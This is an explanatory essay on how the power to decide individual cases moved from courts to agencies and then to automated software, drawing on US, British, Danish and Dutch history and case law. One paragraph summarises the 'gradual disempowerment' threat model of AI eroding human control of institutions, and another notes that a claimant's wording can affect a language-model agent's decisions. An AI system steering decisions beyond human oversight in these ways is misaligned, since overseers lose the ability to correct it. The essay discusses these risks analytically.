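# The Gradual Shift of Governing Authority from Adjudication to Automated Administration

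## What does it mean for authority to shift from adjudication to automated administration?

The shift from adjudication to automated administration is a change in how states decide individual cases, such as how much a person owes in tax or fines, or whether a claimant receives a benefit. In adjudication, a judge or tribunal decides after the person has had a chance to present evidence and argument, and must respond to what the person presented. In administration, an agency carries out law and policy through its officials, routines and systems, usually across many cases at once. Administration becomes automated when software makes the decision, or determines it so fully that an official only passes it on.

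The administrative state consists of the agencies that make rules, decide cases and enforce law under powers from a legislature. Many of its decisions involve no judge. In Britain, agencies' internal reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, according to the *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) from the Law Commission for England and Wales. In some countries, software now makes many agency decisions. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied four areas of Danish policy. In three of them (sickness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software made 70 to 80 per cent of decisions with no official involved, though agencies were still rolling out two of the three systems. Property valuation alone produces about 1.7 million decisions a year, too many for a court to hear each one.

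### Adjudication, rule-making and administration

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), defined adjudication by how the affected person takes part. That person presents proofs and reasoned arguments, and an institution guarantees the chance to do so. The other requirements follow from this. Someone impartial has to receive the arguments, and the result has to stand up to reason, because otherwise the person's participation was a farce. Fuller thought it was a mistake to start from the judge instead. A judge at a livestock fair has the title and is expected to be impartial, but is not obliged to hear the farmer's arguments.

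Other ways of settling things carry no such guarantee. Parties negotiating a contract may argue, but neither has to listen to the other. A judge who sleeps through counsel's argument has failed at the job, while a voter can sleep through a campaign broadcast without wronging anybody.

Fuller thought courts were unsuited to "polycentric" problems, in which each part of the answer changes all the others. If a court set the price of aluminium, the right prices of dozens of steels and plastics would move too. Each possible award would affect a different set of people, so nobody could say who should take part in the case. Fuller saw two suitable methods for such problems, contract and "managerial direction", and administration is largely the second. So moving work from judges to agencies is not automatically a loss. But Fuller's case for a hearing is strongest when the dispute is about a fact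 concerning one person and the answer has little effect on anything else, as when a woman says she never earned the income an agency has attributed to her.

American statute law uses the word much more loosely. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "adjudication" as any agency process for producing an order, and an order as any final disposition other than a rule, including licensing. A computer that grants fishing licences without hearing from anyone could be adjudicating in that sense. Fuller's narrower meaning is the useful one here because the statutory meaning would hide the shift to automated administration.

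Rule-making differs again because the people affected may have no individual right to a hearing. In 1915 the US Supreme Court considered a complaint from a Denver landowner after two Colorado boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 per cent. The Court assumed that no owner had been given a hearing but still ruled against the landowner. Justice Holmes wrote that giving each person a direct voice is impracticable when a rule covers more than a few people, and that they are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". An owner who complained that one property stood out from the rest had the usual right to protest and appeal.

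People get a hearing when the state decides their own case, and they have indirect political influence when it makes a rule. A decision program fits neither arrangement well. Its designers write it once for everybody, as a legislature writes a rule, so nobody gets a hearing on its contents. But each decision it produces is about one person, and an elected body may never have considered the choices built into it, such as how to treat a missing payslip.

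Officials who apply a rule to a case usually have some discretion, meaning they can choose between lawful outcomes. For example, a caseworker may be allowed to accept a late claim for good reason. Work that involves no discretion, such as multiplying a daily rate by a number of days, is easier to program. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)*, a 2024 paper with an example about allocating school places in Spain, proposes that a program check the fixed conditions, then present the lawful options, with reasons, for the school to choose from. According to the paper, most Spanish legal scholars "for the moment" reject full automation where the law grants discretion. It also warns that most procedures need some interpretation even where the official has no discretion.

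### Review and accountability

A person who loses before an agency may be able to seek review outside it, and what happens next depends heavily on the kind of review. In judicial review, a court checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* guidance explains that in England and Wales the court will not substitute the decision it thinks correct, and the public body may be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

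Merits review goes further. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal takes a fresh look at the facts, the law and the policy, considers new information, and can replace the agency's decision with its own. It can review a decision only if an Act or regulation allows it to, and more than 400 do.

The legal scholar Peter Cane, in *Merits Review and Judicial Review*, thinks lawyers exaggerate the contrast between the two, and even suggests that merits review is judicial review in disguise. That may be right as a matter of doctrine, but for somebody whose benefit has stopped, a tribunal that can restart it is still much more useful than a court that will usually send the case back to the agency.

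Both kinds of review developed when people made the decisions. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has asked in a speech whether the methods of judicial review suit automated decisions, since administrative law developed to supervise officials' discretion. The Law Commission has already said that these methods do not suit automated decisions well.

Review by a court is one form of accountability, a term people use for almost any virtue in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship that an observer can check for between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

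Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone or enforce a finding, but parliament can put pressure on the minister, and the minister on the agency. If no consequences are possible, the agency is merely supplying information.

This definition excludes some things that governments call accountability. Publishing a program's source code does not qualify, because no particular forum has to examine it, question anyone or judge anything. Bovens treats such transparency as a precondition for accountability. The actor can be an organisation, so an agency can answer for its software, provided somebody there can still explain what the software did.

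### Software that informs, proposes or decides

Some software only informs an official, for example by putting a claimant's payment history on one screen. Other software recommends a decision, such as refusing a claim, and a caseworker accepts or changes the recommendation. Some software makes the decision itself, refusing the claim, updating the database and sending the letter. Researchers divide this range more finely. A much-cited scale from Parasuraman and colleagues has ten levels, from manual operation to full autonomy. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) suggests regulators could use this scale. Roehl (2022), in *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, identifies six types specifically for public decisions.

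A human in the loop is an official who must approve, or may change, what a system proposes before it takes effect. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a hospital where a fully automated model classes a patient as ineligible for emergency care and the patient cannot get in. With a human in the loop, a nurse must approve or override the model's output before it takes effect.

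In practice, human and automated decisions are hard to separate. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) mapped such systems across state and local government in New South Wales for the state's Ombudsman. It included software that only assists officials, because that software can close off options for them. A chatbot that gives wrong advice makes no legal decision, but the person it misinforms may never apply for a benefit. An official who has one minute per file and cannot see the evidence reviews the decision in name only.

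Definitions of automated decision-making vary as a result. When New Zealand's Law Commission (2026) began a review of the subject in April, it defined the term as the use of digital technologies "to assist decision-making processes". This covers far more than software that decides alone, so counts of "automated decisions" from different countries may not be comparable.

Software that plays the same role in a decision can use different techniques. A fixed-rule program applies conditions that people wrote, such as reducing a payment by a set amount once income passes a threshold, and anyone with the code can trace a result to a line of it. A machine-learning system takes its pattern from data, and its result may come from a large set of numbers that fitted the data well rather than from any single line. Danish property valuation uses such a system alongside fixed rules. A language-model agent,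 a newer type, is built around a model trained on huge amounts of text. It can read a file, consult records and draft or send a decision in several steps. It takes instructions in ordinary language, and the wording of a claimant's letter can affect what it does.

A technique does not have to be sophisticated to have a large effect on people. Revenue NSW, the New South Wales revenue agency, used no advanced AI to issue garnishee orders, which take a debt directly from a person's bank account. Weatherall and colleagues report that the number of orders rose from 6,905 in the financial year 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19.

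### One speeding penalty, decided four ways

In an invented case, Ana drives at 68 km/h in a 50 km/h zone while taking her son, who is struggling to breathe, to hospital. Her country could deal with her in any of these ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When Ana gets a hearing | What a reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing in court | A judge, who chooses both the verdict and the fine | Before any penalty exists | An appeal court can overturn the verdict or alter the fine |
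| Officer with discretion | The officer who stops her, and who may warn her or fine her | At the roadside, informally, if the officer is willing to listen | If she refuses the fine, a judge decides the whole case afresh |
| Fixed notice that she can contest | The legislature sets the amount and a clerk sends the notice | After the notice arrives, and only if she objects in time | A judge can cancel the penalty because of the emergency, but cannot reduce it |
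| Camera and program | The program, using thresholds that the agency and its designers chose | After the penalty, in writing, on two points only | A reviewer can cancel the penalty if the camera was faulty or the car was not hers |

Under the last arrangement, Ana can prove everything she says about her son and still have to pay. This results from the law her country's legislature passed to accompany the cameras, not from the cameras themselves, and the legislature could instead have given her a full rehearing before a judge. The fixed notice moved her hearing from before the penalty to after it without any software. Real traffic-fine systems mix these arrangements.

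The older way also has disadvantages. An officer who can let Ana off can also let off a friend, or treat drivers from certain neighborhoods more harshly. The program fines everyone driving at 68 km/h the same amount. Weatherall and colleagues list speed and consistency as possible benefits of automation, though a faulty program repeats its errors just as fast.

The column headings can be used to test any real system: who decides, when the affected person gets a hearing, and what a reviewer can change. If the answers move away from a decider who must listen and a reviewer who can correct the outcome, authority has shifted, however primitive the technology is. An agency can install an expensive new system without shifting authority if all three answers stay the same.

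### Hollowing out

Suppose Ana's country keeps its traffic court, and the judges keep all their legal powers. But camera penalties now cover nearly all speeding, and the court hears only eleven speeding cases a year. An institution is hollowed out in this way when it loses its practical effect but keeps its formal powers.

The closest idea to hollowing out in political science is "drift". Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use the term for a policy whose effects change because the world around it changed and nobody updated the rules. The standard example is a minimum wage that legislators never adjust for inflation. A tribunal would drift in this sense if its budget stayed flat while the agency it reviews made ten times as many decisions. Ana's court lost its work in a different way. The legislature put a new scheme on top of the old one, which political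 scientists call layering. Either drift or layering can result in hollowing out.

Hollowing out differs from a coup, in which somebody seizes power by breaking the rules and people generally notice. It also differs from open repeal, which leaves no formal powers behind. Legislators vote on a repeal in public, so opponents know what to fight and whom to blame. Ordinary delegation is the easiest to confuse with hollowing out, since any working government hands authority to others all the time. In the parliamentary version Bovens describes, parliament delegates authority to a minister and regularly holds the minister to account for its use. Parliament can also take the authority back. Delegation becomes hollowing out when the accounts given to the institution become meaningless, or when the institution could no longer do the work if it were returned.

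Quiet change is not necessarily permanent. Galvin and Hacker followed drift in American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and found that the people it harmed organised, often through new groups. The process eventually ended in major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Ordinary voters seldom led these efforts, partly because campaigning against drift means arguing about what would have happened if somebody had acted.

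Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and others think that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this view, describes it as predicting that institutions will slowly stop serving human interests and that the process will become effectively irreversible. If the view is right, the loss of authority by courts and tribunals could matter for the long-term future even if no single step looked dangerous.

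## How did authority move from courts to agencies before computers?

In the nineteenth century, American courts did much of the work that agencies do now. In *Building a New American State* (1982), the political scientist Stephen Skowronek called this arrangement a "state of courts and parties". Political parties filled government offices with their supporters. Judges settled many of the rules for property, labour and commerce, one case at a time, because the national government had few permanent officials to do it. Between the 1880s and the 1940s, legislatures moved large parts of that work to agencies, subject by subject. Britain made a similar shift from a different starting point.

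### Railway rates

A farmer who thought a railroad had overcharged him could sue. But the jury heard only about his shipment, and a jury in the next county might judge the same rate differently. Rates are also polycentric in Fuller's sense, since a railroad that charges less on one route may try to recover the money on another.

Some of the early pressure to stop juries from deciding whether rates were reasonable came from judges. According to a history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, courts struck down state laws that let juries penalise any rate they found unreasonable, because a company could not know in advance how to comply. Illinois's supreme court accepted a law that gave the decision to a commission, partly because it removed this uncertainty.

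According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), railroad track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, and a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to address this problem. Its five members could compel testimony and inspect company books. The political scientist Okayama found that the Commission's designers modelled it on a court after critics objected that only courts could decide disputes over private rights.

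At first the courts kept almost all of their authority. If a railroad ignored an order from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Commission had to ask a federal judge to enforce it, and the judge could hear new evidence. Railroads sometimes saved their best evidence for the judge. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly given the Commission power to set future rates. Justice Harlan complained in a dissent that the Commission could no longer "do anything of an effective character". The Commission won only one Supreme Court appeal between 1897 and 1906, according to an encyclopedia entry on *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

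Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission express power to set rates in 1906, after a public debate about the alternatives. Hines (1905), a railroad lawyer, had asked in a pamphlet whether courts could set the lawful rate themselves whenever they struck down an unlawful one. After Congress gave the power to the Commission, the Supreme Court soon narrowed its review of the agency's decisions. In 1910 it told judges not to question the wisdom of the Commission's orders, and by 1913 it was asking mainly whether the Commission had followed fair procedures and had enough evidence.

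Merrill (2011), in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model*, explains that judges borrowed this method from the way appeal courts treat trial courts, which in turn came from the way judges treat juries. The reviewing court reads the record from below and takes no new evidence. On some questions it defers to the other body, meaning that it accepts that body's view instead of forming its own. The Commission had taken the jury's place, and judges kept the questions of law.

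### Injured workers

Workers' compensation removed a class of lawsuits. Before it, a worker who lost a hand in a machine had to sue the employer and prove negligence. The employer could win by showing that the worker had also been careless, had accepted the risk by taking the job, or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. Many injured people got nothing. Employers disliked the system too, because juries occasionally awarded very large sums.

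Most American states replaced injured workers' lawsuits against their employers with workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. The employer paid regardless of fault, and the worker gave up the right to sue in return for payments set by a schedule, such as a fixed number of weeks' wages for a lost thumb. In most states, a board or commission handled the claims.

New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory workers' compensation scheme in 1911, reasoning that an employer who had done nothing wrong should not have to pay. Voters amended the state constitution two years later, and the US Supreme Court upheld a new version of the scheme in 1917. Courts generally still heard appeals on points of law, but claims no longer required deciding whose fault the accident was, the question that had most needed a trial. A board could often settle a claim by checking that the injury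 happened at work and looking up the payment in the schedule.

Congress passed a similar scheme for dock and harbour workers in 1927, which led to the Supreme Court's main ruling on what agencies may decide. Crowell, a federal official, ordered Benson, an employer, to compensate an injured man named Knudsen. Benson argued that Knudsen had not been working for him when he was injured. A federal judge heard the evidence again and agreed with Benson.

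In *Crowell v. Benson* (1932), the Supreme Court largely allowed officials without a judge's life tenure to make final findings of fact in disputes between private people. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that an agency could decide how an injury happened and how bad it was, and that courts would accept its findings if the evidence supported them. Judges still decided questions of law and could retry the facts on which the agency's power depended, including whether Knudsen was Benson's employee. Crowell lost because of that exception, but the decision upheld agencies' general power to find facts, and later courts seldom used the exception.

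The ruling also left some people with a stronger right to court review than others. Sohoni explains in *Agency Adjudication and Judicial Nondelegation* that a direct appeal to a federal court must be available when an agency decides private rights, such as Benson's liability to Knudsen, but that the Constitution does not require one for "public rights". Courts have usually treated claims to government benefits as public rights, so a claimant's access to a judge depends much more on what Congress chooses to provide.

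### A general law for agency hearings

Congress created more than 20 agencies in 1933 and 1934 alone to deal with the Depression. Some worked on a scale no court could have matched. As Caputo notes, Social Security officials used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months. The American Bar Association campaigned for much wider court review of agencies, and Congress passed a bill to provide it, but President Roosevelt vetoed it in 1940.

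The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a compromise, required agencies to hold any full hearing called for by another statute before an examiner with some independence from the agency's investigators. The agency had to base its decision on the evidence presented at that hearing. Courts kept the power to overturn decisions that were unlawful, arbitrary or not supported by enough evidence.

Few people ever reached such a hearing, and Congress did not expect them to. According to *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), lawmakers in 1946 saw informal and formal decisions as consecutive stages of one process. An official would first decide informally, which would end the vast majority of cases, and only the rare dispute that continued would go to a trial-like hearing. Ana's fixed speeding notice in the previous section works the same way, with a hearing only for those who object.

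Caputo thinks that as agencies' work became harder to understand, judges in administrative law repeatedly stopped checking whether a decision was right and instead checked whether the agency had followed the proper steps. This is convincing for railway rates and crop quotas, but less so for a dispute about one person's injury or income, which any judge could follow. Courts gave up those cases because there were so many and legislatures wanted cheaper, quicker decisions.

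### Britain's tribunals

The Oxford jurist A. V. Dicey taught generations of British lawyers that the rule of law meant one set of courts for everybody, including officials. In an 1885 book, he contrasted this with France's separate administrative courts. By 1915 he was worried about Britain, where Parliament had created old-age pensions in 1908 and national insurance in 1911 and had sent many of the disputes to officials and special bodies. The courts had also just considered the case of a Mr Arlidge, who had appealed after his local council ordered the closure of a house as unfit to live in. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that he had no right to appear before the official who decided his appeal or to read the inspector's report.

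Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, went much further in *The New Despotism* (1929). He accused government departments of trying to escape both Parliament and the courts by having anonymous officials decide cases without hearing anyone and by using clauses that blocked legal challenges. In 1932 a government committee rejected the suggestion of a plot but recommended safeguards, which ministers mostly ignored.

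Parliament had practical reasons to avoid the courts. Tribunals were cheaper, quicker and less formal, and many reformers thought judges were hostile to social legislation. Workers' compensation had been in the British courts since 1897 and had produced much litigation. In 1948 the Labour government's new scheme moved it to insurance officers and tribunals.

Britain reformed its tribunals after the Crichel Down scandal, although the scandal itself had not involved a tribunal. Civil servants had refused to sell farmland in Dorset back to the family that owned it before the state took it for a bombing range, and the minister resigned in 1954. The government then asked a committee under Sir Oliver Franks to examine tribunals and public inquiries. Its 1957 report treated tribunals as bodies that Parliament had created to judge disputes, not as parts of government departments, and called for openness,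 fairness and impartiality. A 1958 Act required many tribunals to give reasons on request, widened appeals to the courts on points of law, and set up a council to monitor the system. In 2007 Parliament brought most tribunals into a single structure with independent judges.

Britain therefore made the tribunals more like courts and never sent most of this work back to the ordinary courts. This was probably more useful to a pensioner with a small claim. But the Franks committee could do little for people whose cases never went to a tribunal or inquiry.

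### Weber on why bureaucracy lasts

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, that a fully established bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy. He reasoned that trained officials with written files work faster and more predictably than part-time notables or amateurs. Once these officials run pensions, taxes and permits, everyone else organises their lives around the results, and a stoppage would cause chaos. Individual officials depend on their salaries and careers, and cannot easily stop the bureaucracy's work either.

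Weber also thought that politicians who were supposed to direct officials would be amateurs facing experts. The officials knew the files and could keep them secret. Bureaucracy could also serve almost any ruler. Even an invading army would rather replace the people at the top than dismantle the offices, since it needed the same taxes collected.

The later history of the Interstate Commerce Commission partly supports him. Congress freed most railway rates from control in 1980 and abolished the Commission in 1995, which shows that an agency need not last. But the Commission's remaining duties passed to another federal board, and nobody proposed giving them back to juries.

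### Vermeule, Hamburger and their critics

In *Law's Abnegation* (2016), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argues instead that judges gave authority to agencies voluntarily and for good legal reasons. If a judge accepts, as in *Crowell*, that an agency is better placed to find facts, the judge also has reason to respect its policy choices, which often depend on the same facts. The best reading of a vague statute may in turn depend on policy, so the judge has reason to respect the agency's reading of the law too. A judge who tries to be consistent therefore gives up a little more authority at each step.

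The Supreme Court took the last of these steps in *Chevron* (1984), which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, had reportedly told his colleagues that he went with the agency when he got so confused.

Vermeule's account fits the railway cases well but the 1930s less well, because the Court stopped striking down New Deal laws while Roosevelt was threatening to add justices to it. It is also hard to measure how much deference changed results. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published federal appellate cases, warns against inferring the effect directly from how often agencies win. For example, an agency that expects deference may take more legal risks and so win no more often than before.

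Philip Hamburger of Columbia Law School argues in his 2014 book *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* that the whole development was illegitimate. English kings once claimed power to bind people by proclamation and to punish them in special courts such as the Star Chamber, which Parliament abolished in 1641. Hamburger argues that the American Constitution barred that kind of power by giving lawmaking to Congress and judging to the courts, and that Congress cannot transfer either role. He therefore sees an agency that makes binding rules and judges violations as a return of the royal prerogative.

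City Journal's *How Government Agencies Usurp Our Rights* makes the related argument that agency adjudication took away people's existing right to a jury. The Constitution, it says, guaranteed that right in both civil and criminal cases, except in a few fields such as admiralty and military law.

Jerry Mashaw's *Creating the Administrative Constitution* (2012) had already supplied much of the answer to Hamburger. Mashaw found that Congress gave officials wide powers from 1789. Customs officers could detain ships during Jefferson's trade embargo, and from 1852 federal inspectors licensed steamboats. Law limited these officials, though often with nothing like modern judicial review. Their superiors issued instructions and heard appeals, and a merchant could sue a customs collector personally for damages before a jury. Caputo accepts that this early administration existed but considers it much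 narrower than the modern kind.

Daniel Ernst's *Tocqueville's Nightmare* (2014) covers the period after 1900. Alexis de Tocqueville had feared that centralised administration would make America despotic. Ernst shows that lawyers, including Hughes, worked to prevent this by building court-like hearings into the agencies. Officials had their own reason to cooperate, since judges were more likely to let a decision stand if it followed a fair hearing.

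Mashaw and Ernst do not fully refute Hamburger, because a practice can be old, well regulated and still unconstitutional. But the early Congresses included many people who had helped write or ratify the Constitution, and they evidently saw no general ban on administrative power. Mashaw and Ernst are also more helpful than Hamburger on how people kept officials under control. People could sue the official, appeal to a superior, or insist on a hearing and reasons for the decision. These methods all need an identifiable person who made the decision or can explain it.

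### The decline of trials

Courts held fewer trials as agencies held more hearings. About a fifth of federal civil cases ended in trial in 1938. *The Vanishing Trial* (Galanter, 2004) found that the share fell from 11.5 per cent in 1962 to 1.8 per cent in 2002, and that the number of trials fell by 60 per cent between the mid-1980s and 2002. In state courts in a sample of 45 large counties, civil trials fell from 22,451 in 1992 to 10,813 in 2005 (Galanter and Frozena, 2015).

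The decline has continued. These figures come from the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. Because the courts changed their method, the numbers for years before 2015 may differ from those they published earlier.

| Year | Federal civil cases that ended | Ended during or after a trial | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 213,429 | 9,263 | 4.3% |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1.4% |
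| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 0.4% |

The unusually large number of cases in 2025 explains part of the latest fall in the percentage, but the number of trials also dropped by more than 40 per cent in ten years.

Resnik (2004), in *Migrating, Morphing, and Vanishing*, asked whether trials had disappeared or moved elsewhere. There is good evidence that hearings grew elsewhere. Resnik (2006), in *Uncovering, Disclosing, and Discovering*, estimated that four federal agencies held about two-thirds of a million evidentiary hearings a year, roughly 500,000 of them in Social Security. Federal courts held about 85,000 in 2001, including those before bankruptcy and magistrate judges. According to Resnik (2011), federal agencies had 4,744 judgeships by 2002, while the federal courts had 1,648.

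But these were mostly different disputes. A contract case that would have gone to trial in 1962 was more likely to end in a settlement, private arbitration or a judge's ruling on written filings than to become a Social Security hearing. *The Visible Trial* also treats such rulings as adjudication, and by that measure courts have lost less than the trial figures suggest. The decline of trials is therefore weak evidence that agencies took the courts' work, and better evidence that courts were moving away from live hearings.

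Agency hearings are also harder for outsiders to see. Resnik's team had to telephone officials to get basic numbers, many hearings were closed to visitors, and nobody regularly published the decisions. The hearings could be very quick, too. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that the average Social Security judge decided nearly 540 cases in 2013, more than two each working day.

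### Has the movement reversed?

Since 2024 the Supreme Court has taken several powers away from agencies, but only some of them went to the courts. In *Loper Bright* (2024), a case brought by herring fishermen who objected to paying for the government monitors on their boats, the Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even when it is ambiguous. They must still respect a statute that gives the agency a choice, and they still normally accept an agency's findings of fact if the evidence supports them. The ruling therefore helps a claimant who disputes an agency's reading of the benefits statute much more than one who disputes its finding about how much she earned.

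*Jarkesy* (2024) also returned some fact-finding to the courts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had tried a hedge fund manager for fraud before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the charge closely resembled an old common-law claim for fraud. The ruling did not extend to cases involving public rights, so agencies still hear benefits and immigration cases, which make up most of their hearings.

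The third case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned independent agencies, whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had allowed that protection in 1935 for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026, it overruled that decision by six votes to three and let President Trump's dismissal of a commissioner stand. The majority classed the agency's in-house adjudication as executive power, which the president must be able to control.

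So a company accused by the Commission will still face a hearing inside the agency, but the president can now fire at will the commissioners who make the final decision. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but was uneasy about it, writing that the power to judge disputes in-house remains but is now under the White House.

The limits of the ruling are still unclear. The majority did not decide how it applies to the Tax Court and similar bodies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision may also affect the administrative law judges who hear claims inside agencies. Congress could take powers back from the agencies or require more votes before they act. But Gorsuch expects presidents to veto any law that shrinks their new authority, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

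Caputo thinks the Court's aim in all three rulings was to move power to institutions that it thinks the public can understand and hold responsible. That aim also explains why the same Court told judges in 2025 to defer to agencies on environmental reviews, where deference made the process simpler. It is doubtful that voters can follow thousands of agency decisions through one elected president. *Slaughter* did not restore adjudication in Fuller's sense, because it gave the person before the agency no new hearing and made the final decider easier to dismiss.

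### Gradual, intended and reversible?

Individual transfers of authority were often sudden. An injured worker could lose the right to sue on the day a statute came into force. But these transfers accumulated gradually, over the roughly sixty years from the Interstate Commerce Commission to the Act of 1946, and no legislature ever voted on the overall shift.

The legislators intended the individual steps. They usually debated them in public and considered alternatives, and New York's voters even changed their constitution to make one possible. Hewart's suspicion of a plot found little support. But some of the most important effects came later and from other people. Judges, not Congress, created *Chevron* deference and later abolished it. The lawmakers of 1946 also did not plan for a Social Security system that would decide 629,337 disability claims in one year, as it did in 2013.

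Courts have most easily taken authority back from agencies where they still had the people to do the work. Judges interpret statutes every day, so the Supreme Court could reclaim that job with a single ruling. Mass fact-finding is much harder to return to the courts. If the 853 life-tenured federal judges of 2002 had divided up the disability claims of 2013, each would have had about 740 extra cases a year. Handling them would have required hundreds more judges, whom Congress never provided and, as Resnik points out, the federal judiciary did not press for.

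## How does discretion pass from officials to software?

Once agencies had taken over mass decisions from the courts, low-ranking staff such as welfare workers, tax inspectors and counter clerks made most of them. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats. They meet the public directly, have more cases than time, and have a good deal of discretion over who gets what. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, quote his main finding from 1980, that the decisions and routines of these officials "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a legislature may limit a benefit to people who cannot work, but an official decides whether a particular claimant is employable.

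If Lipsky was right, a program that replaces these officials also takes over some of their policy-making, and somebody has to make the choices built into it.

### Dutch student grants

Bovens and Zouridis followed the Dutch student grants office from the days of paper files to the 1990s. Its officials once had to judge whether each applicant was gifted enough and whether the family was short of money. The ministry saw a grant as more of a favour than a right, so officials had wide discretion, and the main check on it was a superior's signature. If a student's father kept a shop and had no proper accounts, they estimated his income. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Many of them knew the students and phoned to ask how they were getting on. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay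 for an education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and at first they only stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. To print decisions from a template, the office needed a fixed set of decision types. To sort applications into those types, it needed a standard way of assessing them. Once the assessment was standard, the office knew which facts it required and could put those on a form. Facts not requested on the form could then no longer affect the result. The growing number of applicants also pushed the office to standardise.

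By the early 1980s an official could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In 1986 Parliament followed with a Student Finance Act that set out in great detail how to assess applications. A new agency employed people to type in the forms, and the computer decided each application and printed the letter. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

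Another reorganisation began around 1996, after many complaints from students and from staff who felt they were working on a conveyor belt. Applicants were starting to enter their own data by floppy disk and modem, so the agency needed fewer typists. The new system would also take income data from the tax authority and personal details from municipalities. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides the ordinary cases. The remaining staff design and manage the systems, or deal with questions and complaints. The agency was still building its new system when they wrote, so their description of this stage was partly a forecast.

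Some of the old discretion disappeared, along with the rule about sewing. The rest moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who had to decide what a vague term meant for every student at once. For example, they programmed a reading of the travel expense rules that the administrative court later rejected. The error applied to every student those rules covered, whereas a caseworker who made the same mistake would have applied it only to her own files.

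Nobody really decided that discretion should pass to software. Politicians approved the new regulations and the spending on computers, but according to Bovens and Zouridis there was never an explicit debate about whether the change was desirable. By contrast, New York's voters chose workers' compensation when they amended the constitution to take injured workers' claims away from juries.

Bovens and Zouridis, whose other case was Dutch traffic fines, limited their argument to large "decision-making factories". They expected the change to go furthest in centralised agencies that handle many similar cases under a law in the form of "if this, then that". Laws that require officials to weigh several interests are much harder to program.

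### What the later Dutch cases added

Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) looked at newer Dutch systems. In 2014 computers made 77 per cent of the initial decisions on child benefit, a scheme with just under two million claimants. They also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns people filed each year.

Agencies had by then linked their systems into chains. When a municipality registers a birth, the record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares a child benefit application for the parents to check. The bank's decision goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement. Income data moves from employers' payroll software to the tax authority and then to every agency that needs it. A definition of "income" that one agency's designers chose can therefore settle a claim at another agency, even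 if the two schemes define the word slightly differently. Mistakes are also hard to remove. In the systems van Eck studied, staff sometimes could not delete the code for a decision that the agency had withdrawn, and could only add a note that it was wrong.

The group of people with discretion had also grown. The agency that collects traffic fines housed a few software developers in a separate building and let them devise their own improvements. They had no formal power to decide anything, but in practice they steered much of the development. Data analysts, a newer profession, searched the records for patterns that might indicate fraud or a debt worth pursuing, which influenced whom the agency looked at more closely.

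Designers' choices can stay in force after everyone who remembers making them has left, and it can be impossible to find out what those choices were. In both the child benefit and the tax systems, the decision rules were virtually untraceable, even for IT experts, because programmers had been adding to old software for years.

In the newer account, officials still have some influence. Where the law is complicated, they can affect the result through what they enter into the computer. They also handle the cases that the computer rejects, although they don't choose which cases those are. Formally, ministers and senior managers still have to approve every new application or link between systems. Zouridis and colleagues say that researchers know too little about how managers and engineers deal with each other. This is a serious gap in the argument, because if managers examine the engineers' proposals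 properly, they hold much of the discretion themselves, and a parliament can question them more easily than it can question a programmer.

### The disability grid

An agency can move discretion from the person who hears a case to the person who writes a rule without using a computer. The US government did this in 1978 with a printed table for Social Security disability claims.

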